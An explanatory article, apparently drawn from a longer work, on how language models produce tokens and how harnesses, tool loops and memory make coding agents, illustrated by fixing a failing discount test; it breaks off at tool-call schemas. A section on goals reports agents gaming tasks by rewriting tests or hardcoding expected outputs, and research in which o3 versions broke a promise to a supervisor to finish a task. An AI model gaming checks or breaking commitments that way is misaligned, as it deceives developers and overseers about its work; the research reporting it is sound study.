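# How language models generate text, and how memory, tools and loops turn them into agents

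## The parts of an AI agent and the question of its goals

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. So do AI agents, which search the web, operate other software, and write and edit code, sometimes through hundreds of steps without a person directing each one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is an ordinary program, written by engineers, that feeds the model text and acts on the text that comes back. Some authors call it a scaffold.

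People who watch an agent at work often talk about it as they would about a colleague, saying that it wants to find the bug, has a plan or changed its mind. People disagree about whether any of this is literally true of something inside the agent, partly because "goal" and "plan" can each mean several different things. Following a small job from start to finish makes it easier to see where those things are.

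### A failing test

Suppose an online shop gives ten per cent off any order of three items or more. One function in the shop's code computes the total. Beside it sits a test, a few lines of code that call the function on a known order and compare the result with the right answer. Three items at 10 euros each should come to 27. The function returns 30, so the test fails. A developer opens a coding agent and types: find out why the discount test fails, and fix it. (The fault, which the developer does not know yet, is a single wrong comparison. The code gives the discount to orders of more than three items, when it should give it to orders of three or more.)

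The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will get in this call: standing instructions from the agent's makers, descriptions of the available tools, and the developer's request. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. In an example from Willison's *How coding agents work*, "the cat sat on the" becomes six numbers. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both those it takes in and those it produces.

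The model is a neural network. Its output for a given text depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that record how strongly the parts of the network connect. Training sets the weights, and they do not change while the agent works on the shop's code. From the context and the weights, the network computes how likely each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because the model produces only text, it cannot open a file or run a test itself. Instead, it can return a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format that the harness treats as a request to run a program. Here the first tool call is a command to run the discount test.

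The harness runs the command on the developer's computer, appends the result (expected 27, got 30) to the context, and calls the model again. The model returns a request to read the file that contains the discount function, and the harness appends the file's contents too. The next call returns an edit that corrects the comparison, and the call after that returns a request to rerun the test, which now passes. Finally, the model returns a message to the developer with no tool call, and the harness stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same stopping rule in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where the cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

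The model does not change between calls. Each call starts from the same blank slate, as Willison puts it, so the harness has to supply the whole conversation every time. The agent may appear to remember the discount file because the file is still in its context. For next week's session to benefit from this week's, something has to save text outside the model and put it back into a later context. The saved text is kept in a memory store, which might hold a one-line note about where the shop keeps its pricing rules. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the weights to long-term knowledge, the context to working memory, and the harness's storage to a notebook.

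The skill at finding faults comes from training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, developers adjust the network's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of documents, including code. The result is a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a base model can already serve as a rudimentary assistant if it is given the opening of a dialogue in which an assistant replies helpfully. Post-training then adjusts the weights further. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides it into further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. For code, a program can give the reward automatically, for instance whenever the tests pass. So a model with this kind of post-training may have worked on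 many failing tests before it is given the shop's, and been rewarded for making them pass.

### Four things that people call a goal or a plan

The developer's request is a stated goal. Anyone can read it in the context, and it is clear who put it there. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) offers a definition that many engineers would accept: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Here "goal" means little more than that the loop has a stopping condition. The goal may come from a user or from another model, and it implies nothing about the inside of the network.

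Before working on the code, the agent may write a plan: run the test, read the function, correct it, run all the tests. Codex has a built-in tool for making and updating such a plan. The experimental harness built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by storing the plan and pasting it into the model's input on every later turn. The model wrote the plan, but the harness keeps it in the context. Because the plan is part of the context, it can influence what the agent does next, though the agent can also write a good plan and then not follow it.

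Latent planning happens in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Suppose the closing message reads "The cause was an off-by-one error". English requires "an" there because the next word begins with a vowel sound, so the network has to choose the article before it has produced the word that determines it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the continuation is "an accountant". They count it as latent planning only if a single internal representation of the later word causes the model to produce both that word and the earlier words that make it fit.

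Some behavior resembles planning but doesn't meet the definition. A model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 has a predictable future, and a researcher could probably read the coming numbers off its activations, but nobody would say it plans. When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may well represent Austin by the time it reaches "Texas", and that representation may later produce the name. But "is" would have come next anyway, so the representation didn't affect the words before "Austin". The planning in the "an" example reaches only two tokens ahead, far less than a strategy for repairing software would require.

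An internal goal is an objective that the weights or activations carry and that directs behaviour across many situations, whether or not anyone states it. If one network carries the objective of making programs correct and another carries the objective of making checks pass, both will probably make the same edit to the shop's code, because here the real repair is also the easiest way to pass. If the fault were hard to find and the test file were open to editing, the second network might change the test so that it expects 30, or add a line that returns 27 for exactly three items at 10 euros. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls these tricks test-oracle tampering and visible-test overfitting, and lists both among the ways coding agents game their tasks.

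A network could doctor a test without having an internal goal, because hurried programmers doctor tests too, and a network that merely continues text as programmers would could pick up the habit from them. Better evidence would be a goal that persists when the request changes. If the developer instead asks the agent to "explain what this function does", the stated goal is gone, but any internal goal would remain and should show up in other tasks with other wording.

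### The claim and its rival

On one view, an agent can appear to deliberate even though nothing in it holds a goal. Three things are then enough to explain the failing-test case. The developer supplied the objective. The harness kept the agent going by calling the model again after every result. The training documents contained many examples of what people write after seeing a test fail, including the thinking aloud ("the total is too high, so perhaps the discount never applies") that makes the agent's output look like thought. Willison observes that humans can form their own goals and intentions, then adds: "Despite the name, AI agents can do nothing of the sort."

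Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives the philosophical version of the argument. Keshet claims that learned mappings from inputs to probable outputs fully characterise what a language model does, and that any aim its text seems to express is derived and does not belong to the model itself. On this view, picking the next token partly at random varies the output but doesn't amount to choosing. The premise about mappings is right, but it doesn't settle much about goals. A chess program is also a mapping from positions to moves, and some chess programs contain a search for checkmate. Whether a model has goals depends on what its mapping contains. Keshet's main target is moral responsibility, which requires much more than having a goal.

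The rival claim is that training puts goals or plans into the network. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, and on almost every task a model can earn reward by working out what the grader (the automated process that scores the output) is checking for and delivering that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency in intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained copies of the same model on two sets of invented documents, one describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task and the other a grader that rewarded honesty. Then they gave the copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after the first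 set of documents and 9% after the second. The gap was smaller for an earlier version, at 40% and 24%.

Both copies received the same request, so the stated goal cannot explain the gap. Training had changed the weights in a way that made behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader, and further training strengthened that dependence. This is a serious problem for the claim in its simplest form. It does not yet show that the model has one fixed goal in every context, and Højmark and colleagues don't say it does. They treat reward-seeking as something a model shows on a given kind of input, and their measure cannot distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it for some further end. There are also positions in between, such as the idea that goals belong to a character the network simulates.

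### What each kind of evidence can settle

The harness is easier to understand than the model because it is ordinary code. If a plan reappears at every step, the code shows whether the model wrote it again or the harness inserted it. The code also shows exactly what makes the loop stop. The model's weights can't be understood by reading them, because they are numbers that nobody wrote as instructions, and none of them is labeled as a goal.

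Experiments that change one part of an agent can show how much that part contributes. Comparing two finished products can't show this, because they differ in planning, tools and the handling of long contexts all at once. Fan and colleagues therefore kept one loop fixed and varied three components across four models, in 176 settings. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, kept the model and tasks the same and changed only the harness's configuration. With a small context window, the number of programming tasks the agent solved completely rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. So a good share of what looks like the model's ability can come from outside it. The method has limits, however. Fan and colleagues note that switching off their planning tool measures the value of a stored list. A model without the list may still plan in some other way.

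Studying latent planning and internal goals eventually requires looking inside the network. The less invasive method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some fact from the activations. This shows that the information is present, but van Duijn and colleagues warn that the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can intervene, for example by suppressing the representation of "off-by-one" and checking whether the model then writes "a" instead of "an". Evidence of this kind is the strongest about mechanism, but also the scarcest. It requires access to the weights, so most of it concerns small models and narrow tasks, and van Duijn and colleagues found almost none for agents working in a harness.

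Behavioural tests work on any agent, including those whose weights are secret, but several explanations can fit one result. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability, which reveals little about its goals, and that a system with objectionable goals may behave well when good behaviour serves them. In one of their tests, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a target square, and the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. That figure alone can't show whether the agent had a goal of collecting keys or an association left over from all the text in which keys matter. Better tests change which behaviour would be advantageous and measure which way the agent's behaviour shifts, as the o3 experiment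 did.

Researchers can use records of real use to measure frequencies and durations that they cannot measure in a laboratory, such as how long agents run unattended or how often they edit the test instead of the code. They can also use these records to check laboratory results, since Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Explaining the recorded behavior is harder because the model, the harness and the user's wording all vary together. If a log ends with the agent doctoring a test, for example, a vague request could explain it about as well as a bad internal goal.

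Experiments won't settle all of the disagreement, because the parties mean different things by "goal". Conceptual argument can at least specify what would count as one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) asks whether a model's outputs are stable enough that promoting a goal is the best explanation of them, which gives experimenters something definite to vary. Keshet sets a stricter standard, requiring intentionality that belongs to the system itself, and an agent could meet one standard but not the other. No agreed procedure exists for attributing goals to agents. One reason, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), is that animals' likely drives are fairly well known, while a language model's goals and beliefs are both in doubt and have to be inferred from the same behaviour. An agent that rewrites the discount test may be trying to pass by any means,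 or it may believe the test is wrong.

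## How a base model writes text one token at a time

Engineers specify the design of a language model, so nobody has to infer it from the model's behaviour. The design determines how text enters the network, what arithmetic the network performs and how a word comes out. The simplest case is a base model running without a harness.

### From a whole text to the next token

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

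p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.06 as the first token, "test" 0.001 after "the", and "failed" 0.1 after "the test". The probability of "the test failed" is 0.06 × 0.001 × 0.1, or six in a million.

This factorisation is a rule of probability, so it holds for any collection of texts, whether poems, chess games or shopping lists. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function from a text to a probability distribution over whole output texts. A model that works token by token fits this definition, because multiplying its single-token probabilities gives the probability of each whole output text.

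Training compares the model's probabilities with text that people (mostly) have already written. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

For "the test failed" the three terms are 2.8, 6.9 and 2.3, and the loss is their average, about 4.0. The surprising word "test" contributes the most. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a network with a billion weights and measured a loss of 2.67 on fresh text after 5,000 training steps, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% for the right token. The loss cannot reach zero because nobody could predict every word of a novel. After each batch of text, the training software works out how a small change in each weight would affect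 the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Base models are trained on very large amounts of text. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other documents for the first stage of training. Training the larger version, which has 32 billion weights, into a finished base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors.

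### One pass through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. One half of the original network processed the source sentence, and the second half produced the translation. GPT-style models keep only the second half.

If the text is "The discount test" and each word is one token, the network first looks up each token in a table of embeddings, which are lists of numbers (vectors) that training has adjusted along with the other weights. The 2017 network used 512 numbers per token, and GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, used 12,288. Tokens used in similar ways tend to have similar vectors. In the billion-weight model of Şahin and colleagues, "National" with a space in front and "National" without one are different tokens, but their embeddings have a similarity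 of 0.84 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The network also needs information about word order, so the original design adds to each embedding a pattern of numbers that depends on the token's position.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 6 in the original design and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has two parts, and the first is attention, which moves information between tokens. For every token, the layer multiplies the vector by three matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value. To update "test", it takes the query of "test" and computes its dot product with the keys of "The", "discount" and "test" itself (it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results). A large dot product means a good match. A function called softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing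 by the total. The output for "test" is the average of the three values under those weights. For all tokens at once, this is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key. The division by √dₖ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key were independent with variance 1, their dot product would have variance dₖ, so with keys of length 64 scores of around 8 in size would be ordinary. At that size softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, and training has very little slope to follow.

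A token must not receive information from tokens after it, or the network could copy the answer during training. Vaswani and colleagues therefore set the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. With this mask, a single pass over a document produces a prediction at every position, each based only on the tokens up to that point. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The original transformer had 8 per layer and GPT-3 had 96. Different heads can pick up different relations, such as which noun an adjective modifies. Some newer designs reduce computation by limiting attention in most layers. In Olmo 3, three of every four layers let a token attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, while the last layer always covers the whole context.

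The second part of a layer, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately. In the 2017 design, it expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. Each part of the layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it, so information from early layers can survive to the end. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector of the last token, here "test", by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

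### Picking a token and going round again

The software that picks a token from those probabilities has its own settings. Suppose only three tokens could follow "The discount test", and the network gives "failed" a score of 2, "passed" 1 and "is" 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the probabilities in the third column of the table.

| Next token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 |
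|---|---|---|---|---|
| failed | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| passed | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| is | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0 |

The software divides every score by a number called the temperature before it applies softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, which makes the top token more likely. At temperatures near zero, the software picks the top token almost every time. In its developer documentation, Microsoft recommends temperatures from 0 to 0.3 for agents. It also warns that a model can give different answers to the same input even at 0, because of rounding and the way servers group requests together.

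Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p at 0.9, "failed" is not enough by itself at 0.67, but adding "passed" brings the total to 0.91, so the software keeps both and removes "is". A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and if absurd continuations together hold 2% of the probability at every step, a text of 200 tokens will contain about four of them without this cut.

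Suppose the draw produces "failed". The software appends it, the network processes "The discount test failed", and another draw might add "because". This continues until a draw produces a stop token, a special token that marks the end of a text, or the output reaches a length limit. If the first draw had produced "passed", every later prediction would have depended on a text that began "The discount test passed", and the text might have gone on to look for the fault somewhere else. The basic loop has no step for deleting a token, so a model can correct itself only by writing more.

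Running the whole text through the network again for every token would repeat a lot of computation. Because of the mask, the keys and values of "The discount test" are the same whether or not "failed" follows. The software can store them in a key-value cache and compute only the new token's query, key and value at each layer. Microsoft explains that the first token of a reply therefore takes longer than the others, because the network has to process the entire input first.

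The cache saves time but adds no memory beyond the context. It holds results of computation that do not appear in the text, and an early result can influence a much later token, but the tokens and the weights determine every number in it. If the software deleted the cache and recomputed it from the same tokens, the next probabilities would be the same apart from rounding.

### What "statistical pattern" can mean

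People often call this statistics, which is correct, but the word covers very different machines. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, produced imitation English by choosing each word according to how often it follows the word before it. This kind of model is called an n-gram model. It counts runs of n tokens in a body of text and turns the counts into probabilities. For example, if "the test" is followed by "failed" 60 times, by "passed" 40 times, and never by anything else, a three-token model gives "failed" a probability of 0.6 after "the test".

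Most runs of more than a few tokens never occur in the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible runs of five. Even if no run in Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens repeated, the text would fill only about one in fifty billion rows of the table. When a row is empty, practical n-gram systems fall back on shorter runs and lose whatever the longer context would have contributed.

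A transformer uses the same weights for every text instead of separate rows. A change that improves the prediction after "the discount test" will also affect the prediction after "the rebate check", because the vectors are similar. The network can also learn rules that don't depend on particular words. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied one such rule, which predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. They tested it on sequences of random tokens, where a table of common English phrases would not help.

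For a language model, a statistical pattern is any regularity in text that the network can use to lower its loss. For example, names recur, open brackets get closed, and sums in textbooks are mostly correct. Someone who calls a model's answer a statistical pattern has not said whether it came from a stored phrase, a general rule or a calculation.

### Why a base model may not answer a question

A base model given the line "What is the capital of Australia?" will continue the document that the line seems to come from. If that is a quiz sheet, the model may well write another question, such as "What is the capital of Brazil?", but if it is a page of frequently asked questions, the model will probably write an answer. Microsoft describes a base model as a text-completion engine that doesn't follow instructions reliably and may ramble.

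A base model that fails to answer a question may still have the answer in its network, and it often gives the answer when the text is laid out so that an answer is the natural continuation. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 trivia questions with a description of the task but no worked examples, and it answered 64.3% correctly. GPT-3 had not yet been trained as an assistant. Much of what post-training does is make an answer the likely continuation of a question, whatever the layout.

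The distinction between base models and assistants has become less clear since then. Olmo 3's base model goes through a second training stage, called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens that include question-and-answer pairs, instructions with good responses, and long examples of step-by-step reasoning. Other models wrote much of this material. The training objective is still next-token prediction. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that the training text of base models such as Llama and Mistral may also include the output of other language models, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner example of a base model. So if a recent base model answers politely and shows its reasoning, that is weak evidence about what a network learns from ordinary human writing.

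### Learning from the context

GPT-3 became famous mainly because it could pick up a task from a few examples in its context, which is called in-context learning. A few-shot prompt consists of worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in Brown and colleagues' tests, followed by a new case for the model to answer. One example raised GPT-3's score on the trivia questions from 64.3% to 68.0%, and a larger set raised it to 71.2%. Larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Because the weights stayed fixed, whatever the model "learned" was gone once the examples left the context. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training.

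Olsson and colleagues proposed a mechanism, the induction head, which carries out the rule about A and B using two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text mentions "Priya Raman" and later reaches "Priya" again. The earlier head has copied into each token's vector some information about the token before it, so the vector at "Raman" contains information about "Priya". At the second "Priya", the later head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "Raman" and raises its score as the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, confirms that this pair of heads is sufficient for the behaviour in a two-layer model and adds that the mechanism is more complex in larger ones.

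Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads produce most in-context learning in models of any size. They studied 34 transformers. Those with more than one layer formed the heads during a short stretch early in training and became much better at using context during the same stretch. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to the same time. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of their in-context learning. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only correlational.

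Later work has weakened the claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find function-vector heads, they took a prompt with scrambled example answers, replaced one head's output with its average output on proper examples of the task, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. Across 12 models with up to 7 billion weights, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy far more than removing induction heads did. In models above a billion weights, removing induction heads while sparing the main function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads.

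The disagreement comes partly from different measures of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues defined it as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Much of that drop comes from repeated names and phrases, which a copying mechanism predicts well. Few-shot accuracy on a task like finding opposites measures something else, and Yin and Steinhardt showed that the two measures don't always change together.

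Şahin and colleagues tested whether copying has to come first. They trained one model normally and another with a loss that left out every token an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. The second model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences. Yet on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital, it scored 19.5% against the normal model's 20.6%. When the examples never contained the right answer, it scored 22.1% against 15.1%, apparently because part of the normal model's score came from copying answers out of the examples. The models are small, their scores are low, and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that few-shot learning develops from copying.

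Induction heads still matter for some tasks. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added snippets of repeated random tokens to the training text, which increased induction activity but didn't consistently improve few-shot results. Yet removing the strongest induction heads hurt in-context learning more than removing random heads, possibly because some of the strongest induction heads also carry function vectors. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial token sequences. Removing all induction heads reduced two smaller models to chance, while a model with 3 billion weights kept a little of its ability.

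The two-step circuit may also do more than copy tokens. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. It describes a circuit with the same structure as an induction head, except that it passes on "add one" instead of a token.

### In-context learning as inference about the task

Another line of work asks what in-context learning computes and leaves the heads aside. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents hang together. A page of short biographies keeps the same form from line to line, so a good predictor has to work out what kind of document it is in. Let the "concept" be that hidden kind. The prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

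p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

In one example, a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Suppose the prompt can be about only two concepts, people's nationalities or their occupations, and both start out equally likely. Suppose also that each example is four times as probable if the concept is nationalities. The probability of "nationalities" is then 4/5 after one example and 16/17 after two, which makes "Polish" a much more likely continuation than "a physicist". On this account, the examples mostly help the model identify a task it already has, and it doesn't need to learn anything new.

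Xie and colleagues proved that such predictions become as good as possible with enough examples. The proof makes strong assumptions, which are that simple random processes generate the documents, that the model has fitted them perfectly, that the prompt's concept is among those in training, and that each example adds more information about the concept than the prompt's odd format removes. Real text satisfies none of these exactly. The last assumption is needed because prompts join pieces of text in ways that ordinary documents rarely do. For example, few biographies go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

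An exact Bayesian has to satisfy further conditions. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested one of them in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* In a drug trial with results for 50 patients and 50 still to come, a Bayesian's forecast for a later patient should stay the same, on average, if the forecaster first makes up results for some of the patients in between, because invented data carry no information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this condition in some settings, and Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

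Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian. Reordering interchangeable examples often changes a model's predictions, which would not happen with an exact Bayesian. They measured how much worse the models' predictions were than exact Bayesian ones. After 256 random zeros and ones, predictions from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, mixed with a 1% share of uniform guessing, were only 0.020 bits per token worse (a fair coin toss carries one bit). With four symbols the gap was 0.039 bits, and both gaps were roughly half as large for a 14-billion-weight model. The gap was larger for predicting numbers from a linear relationship, at 0.131 bits after 100 examples with one input variable and 0.318 bits with two. The models seem to be approximately Bayesian on simple problems.

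Some recent work extends this account to how predictions change during training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models a network's behaviour as a mixture of two Bayesian predictors whose weights shift during training. One assumes the task is among those the network trained on, and the other allows for new tasks of the same family. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) finds something similar in a kernel machine, a much simpler learner that makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. On a toy problem with 16 training tasks, it first learns the average task, then comes close to recovering whichever task the examples show, and finally drifts back towards the nearest of the 16. In-context learning may therefore not be unique to transformers, at least for problems this small.

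Bayes' rule imposes a harder limit, because a task with zero probability in training keeps zero probability however many examples the prompt contains. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) argues that an agent may still manage such a task by splitting it into parts that its training covered. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) lists alternatives to the Bayesian account, including the idea that the network's layers imitate the steps of a training algorithm. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, still calls in-context learning "poorly understood". Brown and colleagues' question has at best a partial answer. Recognising a known task explains a good deal, but models also handle combinations that look new.

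### What the training objective leaves open

Generating text one token at a time does not rule out planning, although some people argue a network that only predicts the next token has no use for what comes later. The factorisation applies to any source of text, including a novelist who knows the ending before writing the first line, so we can't infer from token-by-token output how far ahead its source has planned.

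Sometimes the next token depends on what comes after it. For example, the answer to "48 × 73 =" is 3504. If each digit is a token, a network might give the first digit, 3, a high probability because it has memorised the line, estimated the size of the answer, or worked out the whole product before writing any of it. All three methods can result in the same loss on that digit.

Training also shapes what the network computes at one token to help it predict tokens much further on. The network predicts the 500th token using keys and values from the 50th, so lowering the loss at the 500th can change how it processes the 50th. As a result, the network can learn to compute information at the 50th token that helps predict later tokens but not the 51st.

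While a base model trains, the text is fixed. The next token always comes from the document, whatever the network predicts, so making one word likelier can't bring about another. Next-token training can therefore reward the network for anticipating the text, but can't directly reward it for steering the text. A base model may still imitate people who were steering their own writing. Reinforcement learning can reward steering directly, because the reward can depend on everything the model has written.

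A network's exact loss does not determine what it can do. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, larger models were better at in-context learning than smaller ones with the same training loss. The training objective does not determine the network's mechanism either. Yin and Steinhardt traced individual attention heads that began as induction heads and became function-vector heads while the objective stayed the same.

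## How a program turns the model's text into actions

Most harnesses have a short loop at their core. In pseudocode, it looks like this:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task
repeat:
    output = call_model(context)
    context = context + output
    calls = find_tool_calls(output)
    if calls is empty: show output to the user and stop
    for each call in calls:
        result = run(call), or an error message if it fails
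        context = context + result
    if the run is too long or too expensive: stop
```

Real harnesses are longer, though little of the extra code is in the loop. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, from Mini-SWE-Agent, whose core is about 100 lines, to Codex, which has about 1.1 million. Most of the difference is code for safety, user interfaces, extensions and connections to other software. Harnesses with more elaborate loops did not tend to score better on coding benchmarks.

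### What passes from one call to the next

Liu and colleagues, who define a language model as a function from text to a distribution over texts, point out that tools fit the same picture. The input to a tool starts as text from the model, and the result has to become text before the model can use it. One round of the loop is then

yₜ ~ f(cₜ)

(oₜ, wₜ₊₁) = run(yₜ, wₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + yₜ + oₜ

Here f is the model with its fixed weights, cₜ is the context at call t, and yₜ is the text the software draws from the model's distribution. wₜ is the state of the outside world, such as the files on the developer's disk. Running the tool call produces a result oₜ and may change that state. The plus signs join pieces of text.

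Only the context and the world carry over to the next round. If someone copied both to another computer halfway through a job and called the same model there, it would produce the same probabilities for the next step. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, uses this to resume jobs after a restart. Its log of messages also serves as its list of pending work.

Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent* gives an example of a program that leaves out the earlier text. A user told a simple chatbot "My shirt is blue" and then asked what colour the shirt was. The program sent the model only the latest message, so the model replied that it had no way of knowing.

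Some of the carried text can be encrypted, so a developer who reads the log may not see everything the model receives. Bolin explains that Codex can receive the model's written reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with the next request, for OpenAI's servers to decrypt. The reasoning is still part of the request, so the model isn't storing it.

### The failing test, call by call

Repairing the shop's discount function takes five calls. The table shows the text each call adds to the context, with the commands slightly simplified.

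| Call | The model wrote | The harness appended |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | nothing | Standing instructions and tool descriptions (from the agent's makers); "find out why the discount test fails, and fix it" (from the developer) |
| 1 | "I'll run the test first." Run the command `pytest test_discount.py` | "expected 27, got 30" (from the test program) |
| 2 | Read the file `discount.py` | The file's contents, including `if count > 3:` (from the shop's programmers) |
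| 3 | In `discount.py`, replace `if count > 3:` with `if count >= 3:` | "OK" (from the harness's editing tool) |
| 4 | Run the command `pytest test_discount.py` | "1 passed" (from the test program) |
| 5 | "The discount now applies to orders of three or more items, and the test passes." | nothing, because the reply contains no tool call and the loop stops |

Much of the information in this transcript came from outside the model. A programmer at the shop put 27 in the test, and the shop's faulty function produced the 30. Most of the edit in the third call copies a line that the harness had just supplied, and the model added only one equals sign. The model also supplied the order of the steps, which nobody had written down for this job, and the decision to stop.

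A real starting context holds more than the table shows. Before the developer's request, Codex inserts a description of which folders its shell may write to, instructions from the user's settings and project files, and the name of the current folder. Each message has a role label (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. The labels reach the model as part of the text, and the model gives one priority over another because it was trained to.

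Each call sends the whole context again. If the starting context has 10,000 tokens and each round adds 1,000, the five calls contain 10,000, 11,000, 12,000, 13,000 and 14,000 tokens, or 60,000 in all. A hundred calls would contain nearly 6 million, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Codex avoids most of the computation by adding only to the end of the context. The old context is then an exact prefix of the new one, so the server can reuse its cached keys and values. When the developer switches to another folder during a session, Codex appends a message about the change and leaves the earlier message as it was. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex lost the cache because it listed the same tools in a different order from one request to the next.

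### How a tool call works

For the model to call a tool, the context has to describe it. The description, called a schema, gives the tool's name, its purpose in ordinary words and the arguments it takes. A simplified schema for the command tool might be:

```
{"name": "run_command",
 "description": "Run a shell command and return its output",
 "parameters": {"command": "string"}}
```

The model's first tool call then has a matching form:

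```
{"name": "run_command",
 "arguments": {"command": "pytest test_discount.py"}}
```

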